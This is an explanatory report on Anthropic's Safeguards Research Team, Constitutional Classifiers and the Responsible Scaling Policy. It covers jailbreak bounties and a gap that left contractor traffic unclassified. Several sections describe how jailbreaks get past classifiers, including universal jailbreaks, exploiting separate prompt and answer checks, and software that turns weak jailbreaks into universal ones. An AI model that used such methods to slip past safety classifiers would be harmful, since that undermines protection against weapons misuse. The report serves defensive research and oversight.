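# Anthropic's Safeguards Research Team and the company's defenses against misuse

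## What the Safeguards Research Team is and where it sits in Anthropic

Anthropic's Safeguards Research Team looks for ways to stop people from misusing Claude, the San Francisco company's family of AI models. Its best-known work is Constitutional Classifiers, a method for detecting and blocking attempts to get weapons-related help from Claude. A larger group, the Safeguards organization, writes the rules on what people may do with Claude, runs the defenses day to day and acts against those who break the rules.

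Claude is a large language model that can answer prompts, write code and operate a computer. Misuse is any attempt to do harm with those abilities, from spam and malware to chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse such requests, but the training doesn't always work. A jailbreak is a way of prompting that gets a model to give help it is meant to refuse. Anthropic's 2025 post *Constitutional Classifiers* gives two simple examples, flooding the model with a very long prompt and typing in odd capitalization. Jailbreaks vary considerably in severity, as Anthropic noted in a 2026 proposal for grading them. Some unlock only minor bad behavior, while others unlock a wide range of harmful output. Universal jailbreaks, which work on most questions in a forbidden domain, are the most worrying because someone building a weapon needs many answers.

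A classifier here is a model that checks whether a prompt or an answer falls into a forbidden category. It can cut off an answer even when a jailbreak has already worked on Claude.

### The 2025 announcement

On February 3, 2025, before it had formally introduced the team, Anthropic credited the first paper on the classifiers to "the Anthropic Safeguards Research Team". The same name appears below the list of 43 authors in that paper, *Constitutional Classifiers* by Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025). Anthropic later introduced the team on the blog of Alignment Science, a neighboring research team. It named Mrinank Sharma as the leader and listed nine other members: Scott Goodfriend, Erik Jones, Taesung Lee, Euan Ong, Alwin Peng, Ted Sumers, Meg Tong, Jerry Wei and Giulio Zhou. Everyone in this group except Jones is listed as an author on the paper.

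The announcement gave the team three main topics: jailbreak robustness, automated red-teaming, and monitoring for both misuse and misalignment. Jailbreak robustness is the study of how well a model and its defenses hold up against jailbreaks. Automated red-teaming uses software, usually another AI model, to attack the company's own system in search of weaknesses. Misuse occurs when a person wants something harmful and the model supplies it, while misalignment occurs when the model itself behaves in ways its developers did not intend, whatever the user wants.

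An early job advertisement, Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Safeguards*, covers the same two kinds of work. It lists five papers as a guide to the team's interests. Four are about jailbreaks, including one on blocking new jailbreaks after seeing only a few examples, and the fifth is about deploying a language model that its operator does not trust. One sample project is to train models to subvert Anthropic's own safety techniques, to find out how often they succeed.

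People disagree about how closely the two halves of the team's remit are related. In the comments on *come work on dangerous capability mitigations at Anthropic*, a 2025 hiring post by the new head of the Safeguards organization, one commenter argued that preventing misuse of Anthropic's own service lowers the overall danger from AI much less than work on misalignment does. The commenter considered misuse a smaller risk and closer to being solved, and said attackers could turn to stolen models or to freely downloadable ones, which were then some 6 to 12 months behind the best. Another commenter thought the main case for safeguards work was that its methods, and the politics around them, might carry over to misalignment. The head of Safeguards agreed that alignment work is extremely important, but defended misuse work on the grounds that good protections at one company push others to match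 them. He added that Anthropic's example had influenced him while he was at Google DeepMind. His argument is a reasonable one for the Safeguards organization, but the carry-over argument matters more for the research team, because its founders promised to work on both problems with one set of people.

According to Anthropic, the Safeguards organization builds the deployment infrastructure, implements safety mechanisms and maintains the user policies. The research team, working closely with it, expected to inform the threat models (the company's accounts of who might do harm with Claude, and how), spot early warning signs of misalignment and identify the most pressing problems. In return, it expected quick feedback on whether its methods worked, and experience of putting them into production. This arrangement makes sense for this kind of research because a defense can do well in an experiment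 and still be useless in a product if it turns away too many harmless questions or costs too much to run, and only the people who run the product can find that out quickly.

It is less clear whether the team sits inside the Safeguards organization or next to it. In the announcement, Anthropic wrote of "close collaboration" with the "broader" organization, which could mean either, but in the job advertisement it called the team a part of the organization. Wei, a founding member, lists his post as "Alignment Science / Safeguards Research" in *Jerry Wei Research Resume*, so the team's boundary with Alignment Science was loose as well.

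### The layers of defense

Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (August 12, 2025) is the fullest description of what the Safeguards organization does. It presents the defenses as layers that apply across a model's lifecycle.

The Safeguards organization first designs the Usage Policy, Anthropic's published rules on what Claude may and may not be used for. The policy covers child safety, election integrity and cybersecurity, among other areas, and gives more detailed guidance for industries such as healthcare and finance. The later layers all depend on it because classifiers and human investigators cannot find violations until someone has defined them.

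Staff use two tools to write and revise the rules. One, the Unified Harm Framework, sorts the possible effects of a use of Claude into five dimensions: physical, psychological, economic, societal and individual autonomy. A scam, for example, does economic and often psychological harm. Staff also consider how likely a misuse is and at what scale it could happen. Anthropic calls the framework a "structured lens" and says it is not a formal grading system. That leaves room for judgment, but it also means the framework produces no score that outsiders could use to check why Anthropic forbids one thing and allows another.

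The other tool is policy vulnerability testing. Outside specialists in fields such as terrorism, radicalization, child safety and mental health help identify areas of concern. Testers then give the models challenging prompts on those subjects and assess the answers against the policy. Anthropic uses the findings to refine its rules, training and detection.

Anthropic's example of policy vulnerability testing comes from the 2024 US election. It worked with the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies extremism and disinformation, to learn when Claude might give out-of-date information. Anthropic then added a banner on Claude.ai that sent people with election questions to authoritative sources such as TurboVote, a voter information service. Jailbreak resistance would not have fixed this problem, because Claude could give outdated answers to voters who weren't trying to misuse it. In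 July 2026, Anthropic still listed policy vulnerability testing as work that "our Safeguards team" does with external experts, and said it regularly updates the Usage Policy to reflect how people use the models.

The next layer is training. The fine-tuning teams train Claude, and the Safeguards organization discusses with them which behaviors the model should and should not have. When Safeguards finds harmful answers in testing, the teams can change the reward models, which score Claude's answers during training, or adjust the system prompt, the standing instructions a deployed model receives before a user's first message. Anthropic also worked with ThroughLine, an outside organization that specializes in online crisis support, on how Claude should respond to people who talk about self-harm. The aim was for Claude to answer more carefully rather than simply refuse to discuss the subject.

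Anthropic runs three kinds of tests before releasing a model. Safety evaluations check whether the model follows the Usage Policy when a request clearly violates it, when the case is ambiguous, and over long conversations. Claude models grade the answers, and people review the grades. Risk assessments cover the most serious subjects, such as cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. For these assessments, Anthropic works with governments and private companies to measure how much a model adds to what a person could do without it, and how well the safeguards hold against the threats Anthropic has defined. Bias evaluations compare, for example, the model's answers to prompts from opposing political viewpoints. Test results can lead Anthropic to change a product. When it was preparing the tool that lets Claude operate a computer, evaluators concluded that the tool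 could help people produce and spread spam, so before launch the company built new detection methods and a way to switch the tool off for suspicious accounts.

Once a model is in use, Anthropic enforces its rules in real time, mainly with classifiers. These are Claude models prompted or specially fine-tuned to detect different kinds of harm, and several can monitor the same conversation. If one detects a likely attempt to make spam or malware, the system can add instructions to Claude's system prompt to steer the reply. In a narrow set of cases, it can stop the reply altogether. To detect images of child sexual abuse on its own products, Anthropic compares a digital fingerprint of each uploaded picture with databases of known material. Staff can also warn or ban an account. The system as a whole has to handle trillions of tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, without much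 extra computation and without penalizing harmless users.

The last layer is monitoring and investigation, which is meant to find patterns that no single conversation would reveal. One tool groups conversations into broad topics so that staff can study usage while protecting privacy. Hierarchical summarization summarizes each interaction, then analyzes an account's summaries together. This can help detect misuse such as an automated influence operation, which may consist of many posts that each look innocent. Threat intelligence staff investigate the most serious cases.

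The research team's three topics fall mainly in the later layers: automated red-teaming in testing, jailbreak robustness in real-time enforcement, and monitoring in the last layer. The team also hopes to inform threat models, which would extend its work to the risk assessments. The announcement does not give it a role in writing the Usage Policy. *Introducing Anthropic's Safeguards Research Team*, a third-party summary, lists the planned projects in more detail and is consistent with this placement. The projects include classifiers that use a model's internal workings, rapid response to new jailbreaks, and Clio, the privacy-preserving tool for grouping conversations. The summary also mentions safety documentation, which doesn't belong to any single layer.

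### Leadership since February 2026

Sharma no longer leads the team. NDTV reported that he announced his resignation on X on February 9, 2026, and MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Safeguards Lead Sharma Steps Down Over Values and Risk* gives that day as the effective date. Semafor covered the resignation two days later in *Anthropic safety researcher quits, warning ‘world is in peril’* (2026). Sharma had been at Anthropic since 2023 and had led the team since it was formed, according to Landymore's *Anthropic Researcher Quits in Cryptic Public Letter*.

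Sharma's letter to colleagues drew wide attention but contains little information about the team. He wrote that he had "repeatedly seen how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions" and that people at the company constantly face pressure to set aside what matters most. He gave no example of an incident or decision, so the letter is weak evidence of any particular failing in Anthropic's defenses. Landymore called it "painfully devoid of specifics". Semafor reported that Sharma had cited bioterrorism among his concerns, but the passage Landymore quotes also refers to a series of interconnected crises beyond AI and bioweapons.

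Anthropic does not appear to have publicly named a successor to Sharma. In September 2026, Lichtenberg's *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (2026) recalled Sharma's departure and identified Evan Hubinger as the leader of Alignment Science, but did not name a new head for Sharma's old team. Willison (2026) identified Dave Orr as Head of Safeguards in June, but that does not establish who runs the research team or whether it still exists under its old name. A list of research teams on Anthropic's website in November 2026 included Alignment, Interpretability, Societal Impacts and the Frontier Red Team, but not the Safeguards Research Team.

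### The problem of attribution

It is often hard to tell which work belongs to the team. Even the first paper, which carries the team's name, has 43 authors, only nine of whom appear in the announcement. The other 34 include Logan Graham, whom Willison identifies as the leader of a different group, the Frontier Red Team. The follow-up paper of January 2026, *Constitutional Classifiers++* by Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), has 29 authors and gives their affiliation only as Anthropic, without naming a team. Anthropic's own post about that paper refers to the researchers only as "we". Four of the 29 come from the original ten, namely Wei, Peng, Zhou and Sharma, who is listed last.

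The company's other pages are no more precise. Anthropic's August 2025 description of the layers lists experts in policy, enforcement, product, data science, threat intelligence and engineering, but does not mention the research team. In *come work on dangerous capability mitigations at Anthropic*, the head of Safeguards credited Safeguards as a whole with building constitutional classifiers. Both credits can be right, since inventing a method and building the version that runs on live traffic are different jobs. But a reader who sees only "Safeguards" cannot tell which group did the work. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports a finished automated red-teaming system, which was part of the team's original agenda, but identifies the builders only as "we".

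Several other teams at Anthropic do similar work, so the subject of a piece of research isn't enough to tell which team did it. *ML/Research Engineer, Safeguards* (2025) advertises jobs on a Safeguards ML team that develops classifiers and also researches automated red-teaming and robustness. *Research Engineer, Safeguards Labs*, an advertisement from April 2026, describes a new team that tests defenses on past data and slices of live traffic before other Safeguards teams put them into production. Anthropic gave Sharma's group a similar role a year earlier and has not publicly explained how the two groups relate.

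The Frontier Red Team is easy to confuse with the research team because of its name. It tests what AI systems can do, focusing on cybersecurity and national security, as Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* explains. It belongs to the company's Policy organization, according to Anthropic's *Research Scientist, Frontier Red Team (Emerging Risks)*. Another group, the Threat Intelligence team, investigates real abuse, and Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) credits it by name.

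Work by temporary researchers is also hard to attribute to the team. Anthropic has credited a member of its Fellows Program with a method that blocks whole classes of jailbreaks after observing a handful of attacks, and called the method a key component of the stricter safeguards it later deployed. The research team included this kind of rapid response in its reading list for applicants and said from the start that it worked closely with the Fellows Program, so it may well have supervised the project.

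## What the Responsible Scaling Policy asks of the defenses

Anthropic's most demanding rules for its misuse defenses come from the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks from its models. Anthropic published the first version in September 2023. It was the first company to publish such a framework, and 11 others have since adopted similar ones, according to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis on the blog of the research group GovAI.

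Under the original policy, if a model reached a certain dangerous capability, Anthropic had to have a matching level of protection in place or pause. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still called the policy a "public commitment" not to train or deploy such models without adequate safeguards.

The policy called its levels of protection AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with ASL-2 as the baseline. ASL-3 consisted of a Deployment Standard against misuse of the models and a Security Standard against theft of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A model needed ASL-3 if it could significantly help people with a basic science or engineering background to obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons.

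### The plan of October 2024

Anthropic (2026) keeps a public log of changes to the policy. The entry for October 15, 2024 describes how the company then planned to meet the Deployment Standard. The plan was non-binding and had four layers, each meant to catch what the others missed.

Access controls came first. Most people would get the standard safeguards, while Anthropic would vet partners, such as safety testers, who needed looser ones, for their trustworthiness and the benefits of their work. Real-time classifiers on prompts and answers came next. They would update their results as the model wrote, so users wouldn't have to wait for a check on the finished answer.

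A slower set of classifiers would afterwards run the checks that need more compute. In one possible setup, Claude 3 Haiku, which takes less compute to run, would scan the traffic and pass anything suspicious to the stronger Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Finally, Anthropic would look for jailbreaks that had worked and respond quickly, mainly by retraining the classifiers. Until a patch was ready, it could change the model's prompt. It would send difficult cases to human reviewers.

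The last two layers mostly deal with attacks that have already got through. Anthropic therefore planned from the start for defenses that would sometimes fail, and it later used this point to argue about how strict its standard was.

### The seven requirements

The Deployment Standard required Anthropic to show that its measures "make us robust to persistent attempts to misuse" the dangerous capability. It set out seven areas that Anthropic had to address to show this. Anthropic explained how it met these requirements in two May 2025 reports, *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* and *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*.

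| Area | What Anthropic had to do | What it offered in May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Threat modeling | Make a compelling case that it had mapped the ways someone could misuse the system catastrophically | Consultations with experts; the details stay internal |
| Defense in depth | Build a series of layers that catch what earlier ones miss | Training the model to refuse, real-time classifiers, offline monitoring, bug bounty, threat intelligence |
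| Red-teaming | Show that realistic attackers are highly unlikely to get seriously dangerous information consistently | Tests during research and before release, and the bug bounty |
| Rapid remediation | Show that it will find and fix jailbreaks before they add meaningfully to the danger | Techniques for retraining classifiers quickly |
| Monitoring | State in advance what evidence would show that risk is within the accepted range, and review it regularly | Offline monitoring, bug bounty, threat intelligence |
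| Trusted users | Set criteria for reducing safeguards for some users, and show that other controls give equivalent assurance | Manual vetting and continued monitoring |
| Third-party environments | Document how models meet the criteria on partners' platforms | The same classifiers and access controls everywhere; the full documentation stays internal |

### The case Anthropic made in May 2025

Claude Opus 4 was the first model Anthropic released under ASL-3. Anthropic applied the standard as a precaution because it could no longer rule out that the model needed this level of protection, though it had not established that it did. Opus 4 did clearly better than its predecessor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on some tests related to CBRN weapons, and some outside testers found it different in kind from any model they had tried. Anthropic kept open the option of going back to ASL-2.

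The safeguards report starts from a threat model that Anthropic developed with the consultancy Deloitte, the biosecurity group SecureBio and other experts. Under this model, a person without specialist training would need help with dozens of queries over weeks or months to build a weapon. Anthropic therefore concentrated on what it called "highly effective universal jailbreaks", meaning those that still produce detailed, accurate answers.

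Anthropic listed six measures against them. Two rest largely on published research. The real-time classifiers come from the paper by Sharma and colleagues that carries the Safeguards Research Team's name. For rapid response, Anthropic cited *Rapid Response*, a 2024 paper by Peng and colleagues, in which a language model writes many variations on a newly discovered jailbreak and a classifier trains on them. Anthropic called this research an important reason it believed it could fix jailbreaks fast enough to meet the standard. It expected simple fixes to take 1 to 10 days and new kinds of defense to take weeks or months.

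The other four measures are mainly operational, and depend more on Anthropic consistently doing the work properly than on a scientific result. Offline monitoring uses stronger classifiers that can take longer to run. They can't stop an answer, but they can reveal jailbreaks and show how often the real-time classifiers fail. Staff vet customers whose legitimate work needs an exemption from the classifiers. A bug bounty pays outsiders $1,500 to $26,000 for a universal jailbreak, and outside threat intelligence firms watch public forums and black markets for jailbreaks and stolen credentials.

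Anthropic then examined seven ways an attacker might still get sustained help. It considered a publicly known universal jailbreak the most important, because such jailbreaks were easy to find for most AI models at the time. It argued that they would be rare for its guarded models because they are hard to discover, and because it would learn of them through the bounty and threat intelligence and could then patch them. It expected one to be available on at most 1 day in every 5 to 10, and thought the answers obtained with it would probably be worse than those of an unguarded model.

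Anthropic thought the other six routes were unlikely. An attacker looking for a private jailbreak would have to find it long before any of the bounty hunters did, and one who bought a jailbreak would need a seller who told no one else. An attacker could also exploit a trusted customer's exemption, steal the model weights, use a stolen copy that someone else had made available, or piece together what they needed from the answers to harmless-looking questions.

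The estimate for public jailbreaks allows for as many as 6 to 12 days during a two-month weapons project when a working jailbreak is freely available. That is tolerable only if an attacker needs steady help throughout. Anthropic acknowledged that someone might instead get a good plan in a short time and carry it out without the model, and said it had no confident view of how likely this was. In that case, even one day of access could matter, although degraded answers would still be an obstacle.

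Anthropic also admitted that its protection was weaker against approaches to CBRN weapons it had not focused on. The real-time classifiers initially covered only biological weapons, though the capability threshold also covered chemical, radiological and nuclear ones. Anthropic did its most extensive red-teaming on earlier, larger classifiers than the ones it deployed, so the deployed system might be easier to break.

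### Who decides what "robust" means

The argument also depends on how one interprets the standard. Anthropic interpreted it qualitatively, as requiring the company to identify the most likely paths by which AI could help individuals make and use CBRN weapons, and to put "significant obstacles" in those paths. It gave several reasons for not setting a numerical target or demanding complete protection.

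No one has real-world statistics for calculating the risk of an AI-assisted attack, so a precise target would have had little basis. The standard also contained rules on monitoring and on fixing jailbreaks, which would be pointless if it required defenses that never fail. The RSP as a whole called for measures in proportion to the risk, which Anthropic took to rule out extreme restrictions with little benefit. Anthropic added that almost anyone could easily use universal jailbreaks when it made the commitment, and that the standard was meant to change this.

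The obvious objection is that Anthropic interpreted its own rule in the same document in which it concluded that it had complied. To its credit, it published the interpretation and described stricter ones. Anthropic is also right that no classifier can be perfect, but the standard's own red-teaming requirement demands more than "significant obstacles", since it says realistic attackers must be "highly unlikely" to succeed consistently. Outsiders can't settle whether Anthropic chose the right paths to block, because it keeps the details of its threat models secret to avoid helping attackers. That is a good reason for secrecy, but it leaves the public relying on Anthropic's judgment for the part of the argument that most needs support.

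Anthropic promised to reassess the safeguards at least once a year, and to investigate and correct within 30 days any change that could materially weaken its case for them. It listed possible responses, such as stronger classifiers or larger bounties, but did not commit to any of them.

### The rewrite of February 2026

On February 24, 2026, Anthropic replaced this framework with its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026). The new policy separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry would need to do to keep catastrophic risks low. Anthropic uses the industry recommendations as a guide, but doesn't promise to follow them if its competitors don't. The latest version appears to be *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which has been in force since July 8 and has the same structure.

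For known types of chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic still commits to maintaining or improving its ASL-3 protections. These must include classifier guards "at least as robust as our initial Constitutional Classifiers", which began as a research project.

But that minimum is hard to check. Anthropic gives no figure for it, and "initial" could mean the research prototype or the smaller classifiers it first put into production. Anthropic also says it can't guarantee results against attackers who keep adapting. Williams and Freund point out that it is unclear whether Anthropic would pause if it failed to keep the promises that remain.

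A higher threshold covers novel weapons. At that threshold, Anthropic plans to extend protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more uses of its models. In February, the threshold applied to AI that could "significantly help" threat actors such as moderately resourced teams with expert backing. Since May, a model has had to be able to stand in for scarce, world-class human experts. The change partly loosens the policy, but it also widens the threshold to include weapons that could do about as much harm as COVID-19, where the earlier wording required far more. The timing is awkward because, as The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports, Anthropic now thinks its models may give significant help to the relevant threat actors without meeting the new definition.

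The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi, 2026) said in *Anthropic Risk Report* that he takes such thresholds seriously but no longer literally. He expects AI companies to revise a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless, and to act on an obvious danger even if the model technically falls short of the threshold. He thinks Anthropic's release decisions have been good so far. But he also thinks companies should honor their thresholds even when doing so seems silly, because otherwise there is little point in agreeing on them in advance.

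Version 3.0 also introduced two public documents. One, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, lists goals for security, safeguards, alignment and policy. These goals are "not hard commitments", but Anthropic promises to grade its own progress in public and to try not to weaken a goal just because it can't meet it. By October 2026, Anthropic had recorded in the Roadmap that it completed a red-teaming goal early, postponed a security research goal by four and a half months and decided not to set a further goal on data retention.

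Risk Reports, due every three to six months, assess how dangerous the models remain with the safeguards in place. They cover all publicly deployed models and some internal ones. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, normally approve the reports.

Williams and Freund worried most about the loss of the commitment to pause, which they think makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. They also objected that Anthropic is "grading its own homework", because it sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. They suggested promises Anthropic could easily have made on its own, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or board approval before it deploys the most capable models.

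Anthropic replied that catastrophic risk depends on every leading developer. It argued that if a careful company paused while others went ahead, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic conceded that this had not yet happened. Williams and Freund largely accepted the argument and came to see the rewrite more favorably, partly because an escape clause had always made the old commitment conditional. They also noted that Anthropic had not lowered any existing protection. The collective-action argument justifies dropping the pause better than it justifies the self-grading, since a company can submit to outside review without waiting for its rivals.

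Anthropic must obtain outside review of a Risk Report in only two cases. The first is when the report is significantly redacted and covers a model that crosses the threshold for automating AI research. The second is when the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, asks for a review. The trust had not asked for one as of the August 2026 report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) is a detailed outside assessment, but it does not cover the section on weapons.

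The threshold for automating AI research could soon matter for the misuse defenses too. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Anthropic determined that it had met this threshold based on the models it expects to build, though it judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not. At this threshold, the industry recommendations call for defenses that even well-resourced attackers would be unlikely to jailbreak reliably. In its own plan, Anthropic promises better red-teaming but doesn't guarantee that level of safety.

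### Which models the protections cover, and where they failed

Anthropic reserves ASL-3 protections for its most powerful models, those that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. Claude Mythos Preview is one of these models, and *CB Threat Models*, a summary of Anthropic's assessment of it, lists classifiers, vetted exemptions, a bug bounty and threat intelligence among its protections. Anthropic judged in 2025 that Claude Sonnet 4, a weaker model than Opus 4, did not come close to needing ASL-3 protections. In its first Risk Report, in February 2026, Anthropic assessed models under ASL-2 and ASL-3 separately.

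In August, Anthropic disclosed in its *Risk Report* (2026) that the protections for these models had a gap on the platforms where contractors talk to the models and give feedback on them. The Next Web reports that the biological weapons classifiers ran on none of this traffic from May 2025, when Anthropic first deployed them, until April 2026. About 50,000 people had access, and they generated about 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted these people, many without screening that could stop even attackers with basic skills, and Anthropic thinks a malicious person could probably have been hired.

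This is a serious failure of defense in depth. A software setting meant for internal use turned off both the blocking and the recording of flagged exchanges, so the later layers could not catch what the first had missed. The safeguards report had treated abuse of a trusted customer's exemption as unlikely because Anthropic would vet and monitor those customers, but here a large group had unguarded access without equivalent vetting or monitoring.

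The gap seems to have done little or no harm. Anthropic had another Claude model search the contractors' side of the exchanges, and it flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from red-teaming. Staff read the remaining 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic still raised its assessment of the risk in February from "very low" to "low", and said the discovery made it more likely that there were similar problems it didn't know about.

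## How research on jailbreaks becomes a production defense

The classifiers that Anthropic failed to run on its contractors' traffic began as a research prototype. It was hard to break, but it refused too many harmless questions and cost too much to run. Much of the later work has aimed to fix both problems without making the classifiers easier to get around.

### How the method works

Sharma and colleagues start by writing a constitution, a plain-language list of what the classifiers should allow and block. For chemical weapons, the list allows explanations of high-school chemistry and blocks help with acquiring restricted chemicals. Without the permitted categories, the classifiers block too much.

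A language model then turns the rules into training data. Sharma and colleagues used a "helpful-only" model, one not trained to refuse harmful requests, to write and answer prompts in every category. They translated and reworded these examples, recast them in the style of known jailbreaks, and had a model invent new attacks. They also added harmless questions from contractors. When a new threat appears, Anthropic can edit the constitution and generate new examples without waiting to collect real attacks.

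Two classifiers learn from this data. The input classifier checks the prompt, and the output classifier checks the answer as Claude writes it. During training, the output classifier estimates after every token how likely the full text is to be harmful, and learns from the label on the full text. In use, the system stops the answer as soon as this estimate passes a threshold.

### The prototype and the revised version

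The prototype used classifiers built from Claude 3.5 Sonnet and covered CBRN weapons. Anthropic invited 405 people to attack it through HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties, and 183 actively took part. They had two months to find a single jailbreak that would get answers to ten forbidden questions, and could earn up to $15,000. Sharma and colleagues estimate that the participants spent more than 3,000 hours trying.

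Nobody succeeded. A model graded each answer by checking it against a list of details that an unguarded model would be likely to give. No participant got all ten answers to be even half as detailed as the unguarded model's, and none got more than six that were similarly detailed to the unguarded model's.

One report looked like a universal jailbreak at first, but the cause was a software error. The system kept sending text, up to 128 tokens, after the classifier flagged an answer. The gap on the contractor platforms was a much larger failure of the same kind. In both cases the fault was in the software around the classifiers, so their accuracy didn't matter.

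For the revised version, the researchers used smaller classifiers, built from Claude 3.5 Haiku, and a constitution about chemical weapons. They tested this version with 10,000 machine-written jailbreak prompts, and the success rate fell from 86% without classifiers to 4.4% with them. In a sample of 5,000 ordinary Claude.ai conversations, refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, which Anthropic noted was not statistically significant. Computing costs rose by 23.7%.

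The two sets of results come from different versions of the system. People spent those 3,000 hours attacking the prototype, which refused too much to be practical. The low refusal rate was measured on the revised version, which the researchers tested with automated attacks.

### The public challenge

From February 3 to 10, 2025, Anthropic let anyone try to jailbreak a guarded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The challenge had eight questions about chemical weapons, and for five days nobody got past all of them. By the end, 339 people had got past the first question and four had got past all eight. Those four took 50 hours on average, and the fastest took an estimated 33.

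Anthropic decided that one of the four had found a universal jailbreak and another had come close. The other two got through every question, but their methods did not carry over well enough from one question to the next to count as universal. Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000.

The company pointed out that a real attack would be harder in two ways. An automatic grader told participants when an answer was detailed enough, whereas a criminal could find that out only by trying to follow the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, but in production it could patch them. Both points are fair, but 33 hours is not long for someone who plans to spend weeks or months on a weapon. It is more reassuring that only 4 of the 339 participants succeeded.

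Anthropic also found that on seven of the eight questions, successful jailbreaks produced answers with fewer of the expected details than an unguarded model's answers. But participants moved on as soon as they had a passing score, as Anthropic acknowledged in its safeguards report. The scores may therefore understate how much detail participants could have extracted.

### What changed at deployment in May 2025

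Before it released Claude Opus 4 under the ASL-3 Deployment Standard, Anthropic ran another bug bounty with HackerOne on an updated version of the classifiers, which it announced in *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*. The bounty and other tests turned up several working jailbreaks. Most of these badly degraded the model's answers, and Anthropic said it had effective fixes for all of them.

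The production classifiers were smaller than those in the public challenge, and Anthropic also wanted them to raise fewer false alarms, which usually means letting more borderline requests through. The company warned that both changes might make the classifiers less robust. It also said that some questions are easier to jailbreak than others, and that attackers would probably adapt once guarded models became common.

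In automated tests, however, the new system did better. Anthropic replayed successful attacks from its earlier bounty testing, and the system it planned to release blocked 98.3% of them. The older system, which had withstood thousands of hours of human attacks, blocked 93.1%. This is good evidence that the new classifiers handled known attacks better, but replaying old attacks doesn't test how a system holds up against people who adapt to its defenses.

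Anthropic expected simple repairs to take 1 to 10 days and redesigns to take weeks to months. To test a simple repair, it divided about 16,000 prompts from earlier red-teaming by date and trained a classifier on variations of the older attacks. The success rate of the newer attacks fell from 11% to 0.53%.

Training the new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes, and evaluating it took one or two hours. Putting it into production could take days, so faster training would do little to shorten the wait. The repair also raised the false alarm rate on a set of difficult biology questions from 17.9% to 21.5%. Anthropic thought more examples of harmless advanced biology would fix this, but until then biologists would face more false alarms.

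Fast repairs also depend on early reports, so the bounty has to pay enough to attract them. Anthropic calculated that its top reward of $26,000 would pay a skilled tester $520 an hour if a jailbreak took 50 hours to find. It planned to check whether jailbreaks were worth more on the black market.

### What government testers contributed

Two government bodies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), attacked several versions of the classifiers before and after deployment. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes what they found. Anthropic gave them access to much more than an ordinary attacker has, including unguarded models, design documents, lists of specific prohibited requests and the classifiers' scores.

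The testers found several kinds of weakness, and Anthropic patched some of them individually. One universal jailbreak exposed a deeper problem, so Anthropic restructured its safeguards to address the whole class of attacks. The testers also built software that refined a weak jailbreak into an effective universal one.

This is Anthropic's own account, but a company has little reason to invent a claim that outsiders forced it to redesign its defenses. Because the testers had unusual access, their results are more useful as a warning about what a skilled, well-funded group might eventually manage. They don't show how long a typical criminal would need.

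### The January 2026 successor

The redesign may have been an early form of the system in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, which came out four months later. In that paper, Cunningham and colleagues thank both institutes for testing versions of their classifiers.

The researchers had found that checking prompts and answers separately missed some attacks, because a harmful answer can look harmless without its prompt. Attacks that exploited this tended to make the model less capable. One lowered Claude Opus 4's score on a difficult science test from 74.2% to 32.3%, but another lowered it only to 49%. The researchers took the difference as a sign that attackers could probably find methods that degraded the answers less.

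They replaced the input classifier with an "exchange classifier", which judges the answer in the context of the prompt, and tested it without a separate output classifier. The exchange classifier was harder to get around but cost about 50% more to run than the previous system.

The researchers tried a two-stage system to reduce the cost. A small classifier checks every exchange and passes anything suspicious to a larger one. Many false alarms are acceptable at the first stage because the small classifier doesn't refuse anything by itself.

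The larger classifier uses about three times as much compute per exchange as the small one and checks about 10% of exchanges. If the small classifier uses 1 unit of compute per exchange, the two together use an average of 1 + (0.1 × 3) = 1.3 units. The small classifier accounts for 1/1.3 of that, or about 77%, so any large reduction in compute had to come from the first check.

The two-stage system cost 5.4 times less than the exchange classifier, partly because of newer models and more efficient software. In the bounty, no single jailbreak got answers to all eight questions with detail similar to an unguarded model's. But Cunningham and colleagues disclose in a footnote that expert testers outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks for this system, using automated tools and substantial effort. A bounty that turns up no universal jailbreak is therefore weak evidence that the best attackers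 would fail.

### Reading the model's internal activations

To reduce the computation needed for the first check, the researchers used Claude's activations, the large sets of numbers it computes as it processes text. A linear probe multiplies each of these numbers by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability that the exchange is harmful. Because Claude has already computed the activations, the probe adds almost no computation. In an example using Google's open Gemma models, the researchers calculated that a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with roughly 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

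Training a probe to work on unfinished answers was harder. If two answers begin with the same harmless paragraph and only one becomes dangerous, a probe trained on the label of each full answer will treat the shared opening as 50% likely to be harmful. The researchers changed the training so that the probe is barely penalized for rating the opening as harmless, but heavily penalized for confidently flagging an answer that stays harmless. They also averaged its scores over 16 tokens so that one odd word would not trigger it.

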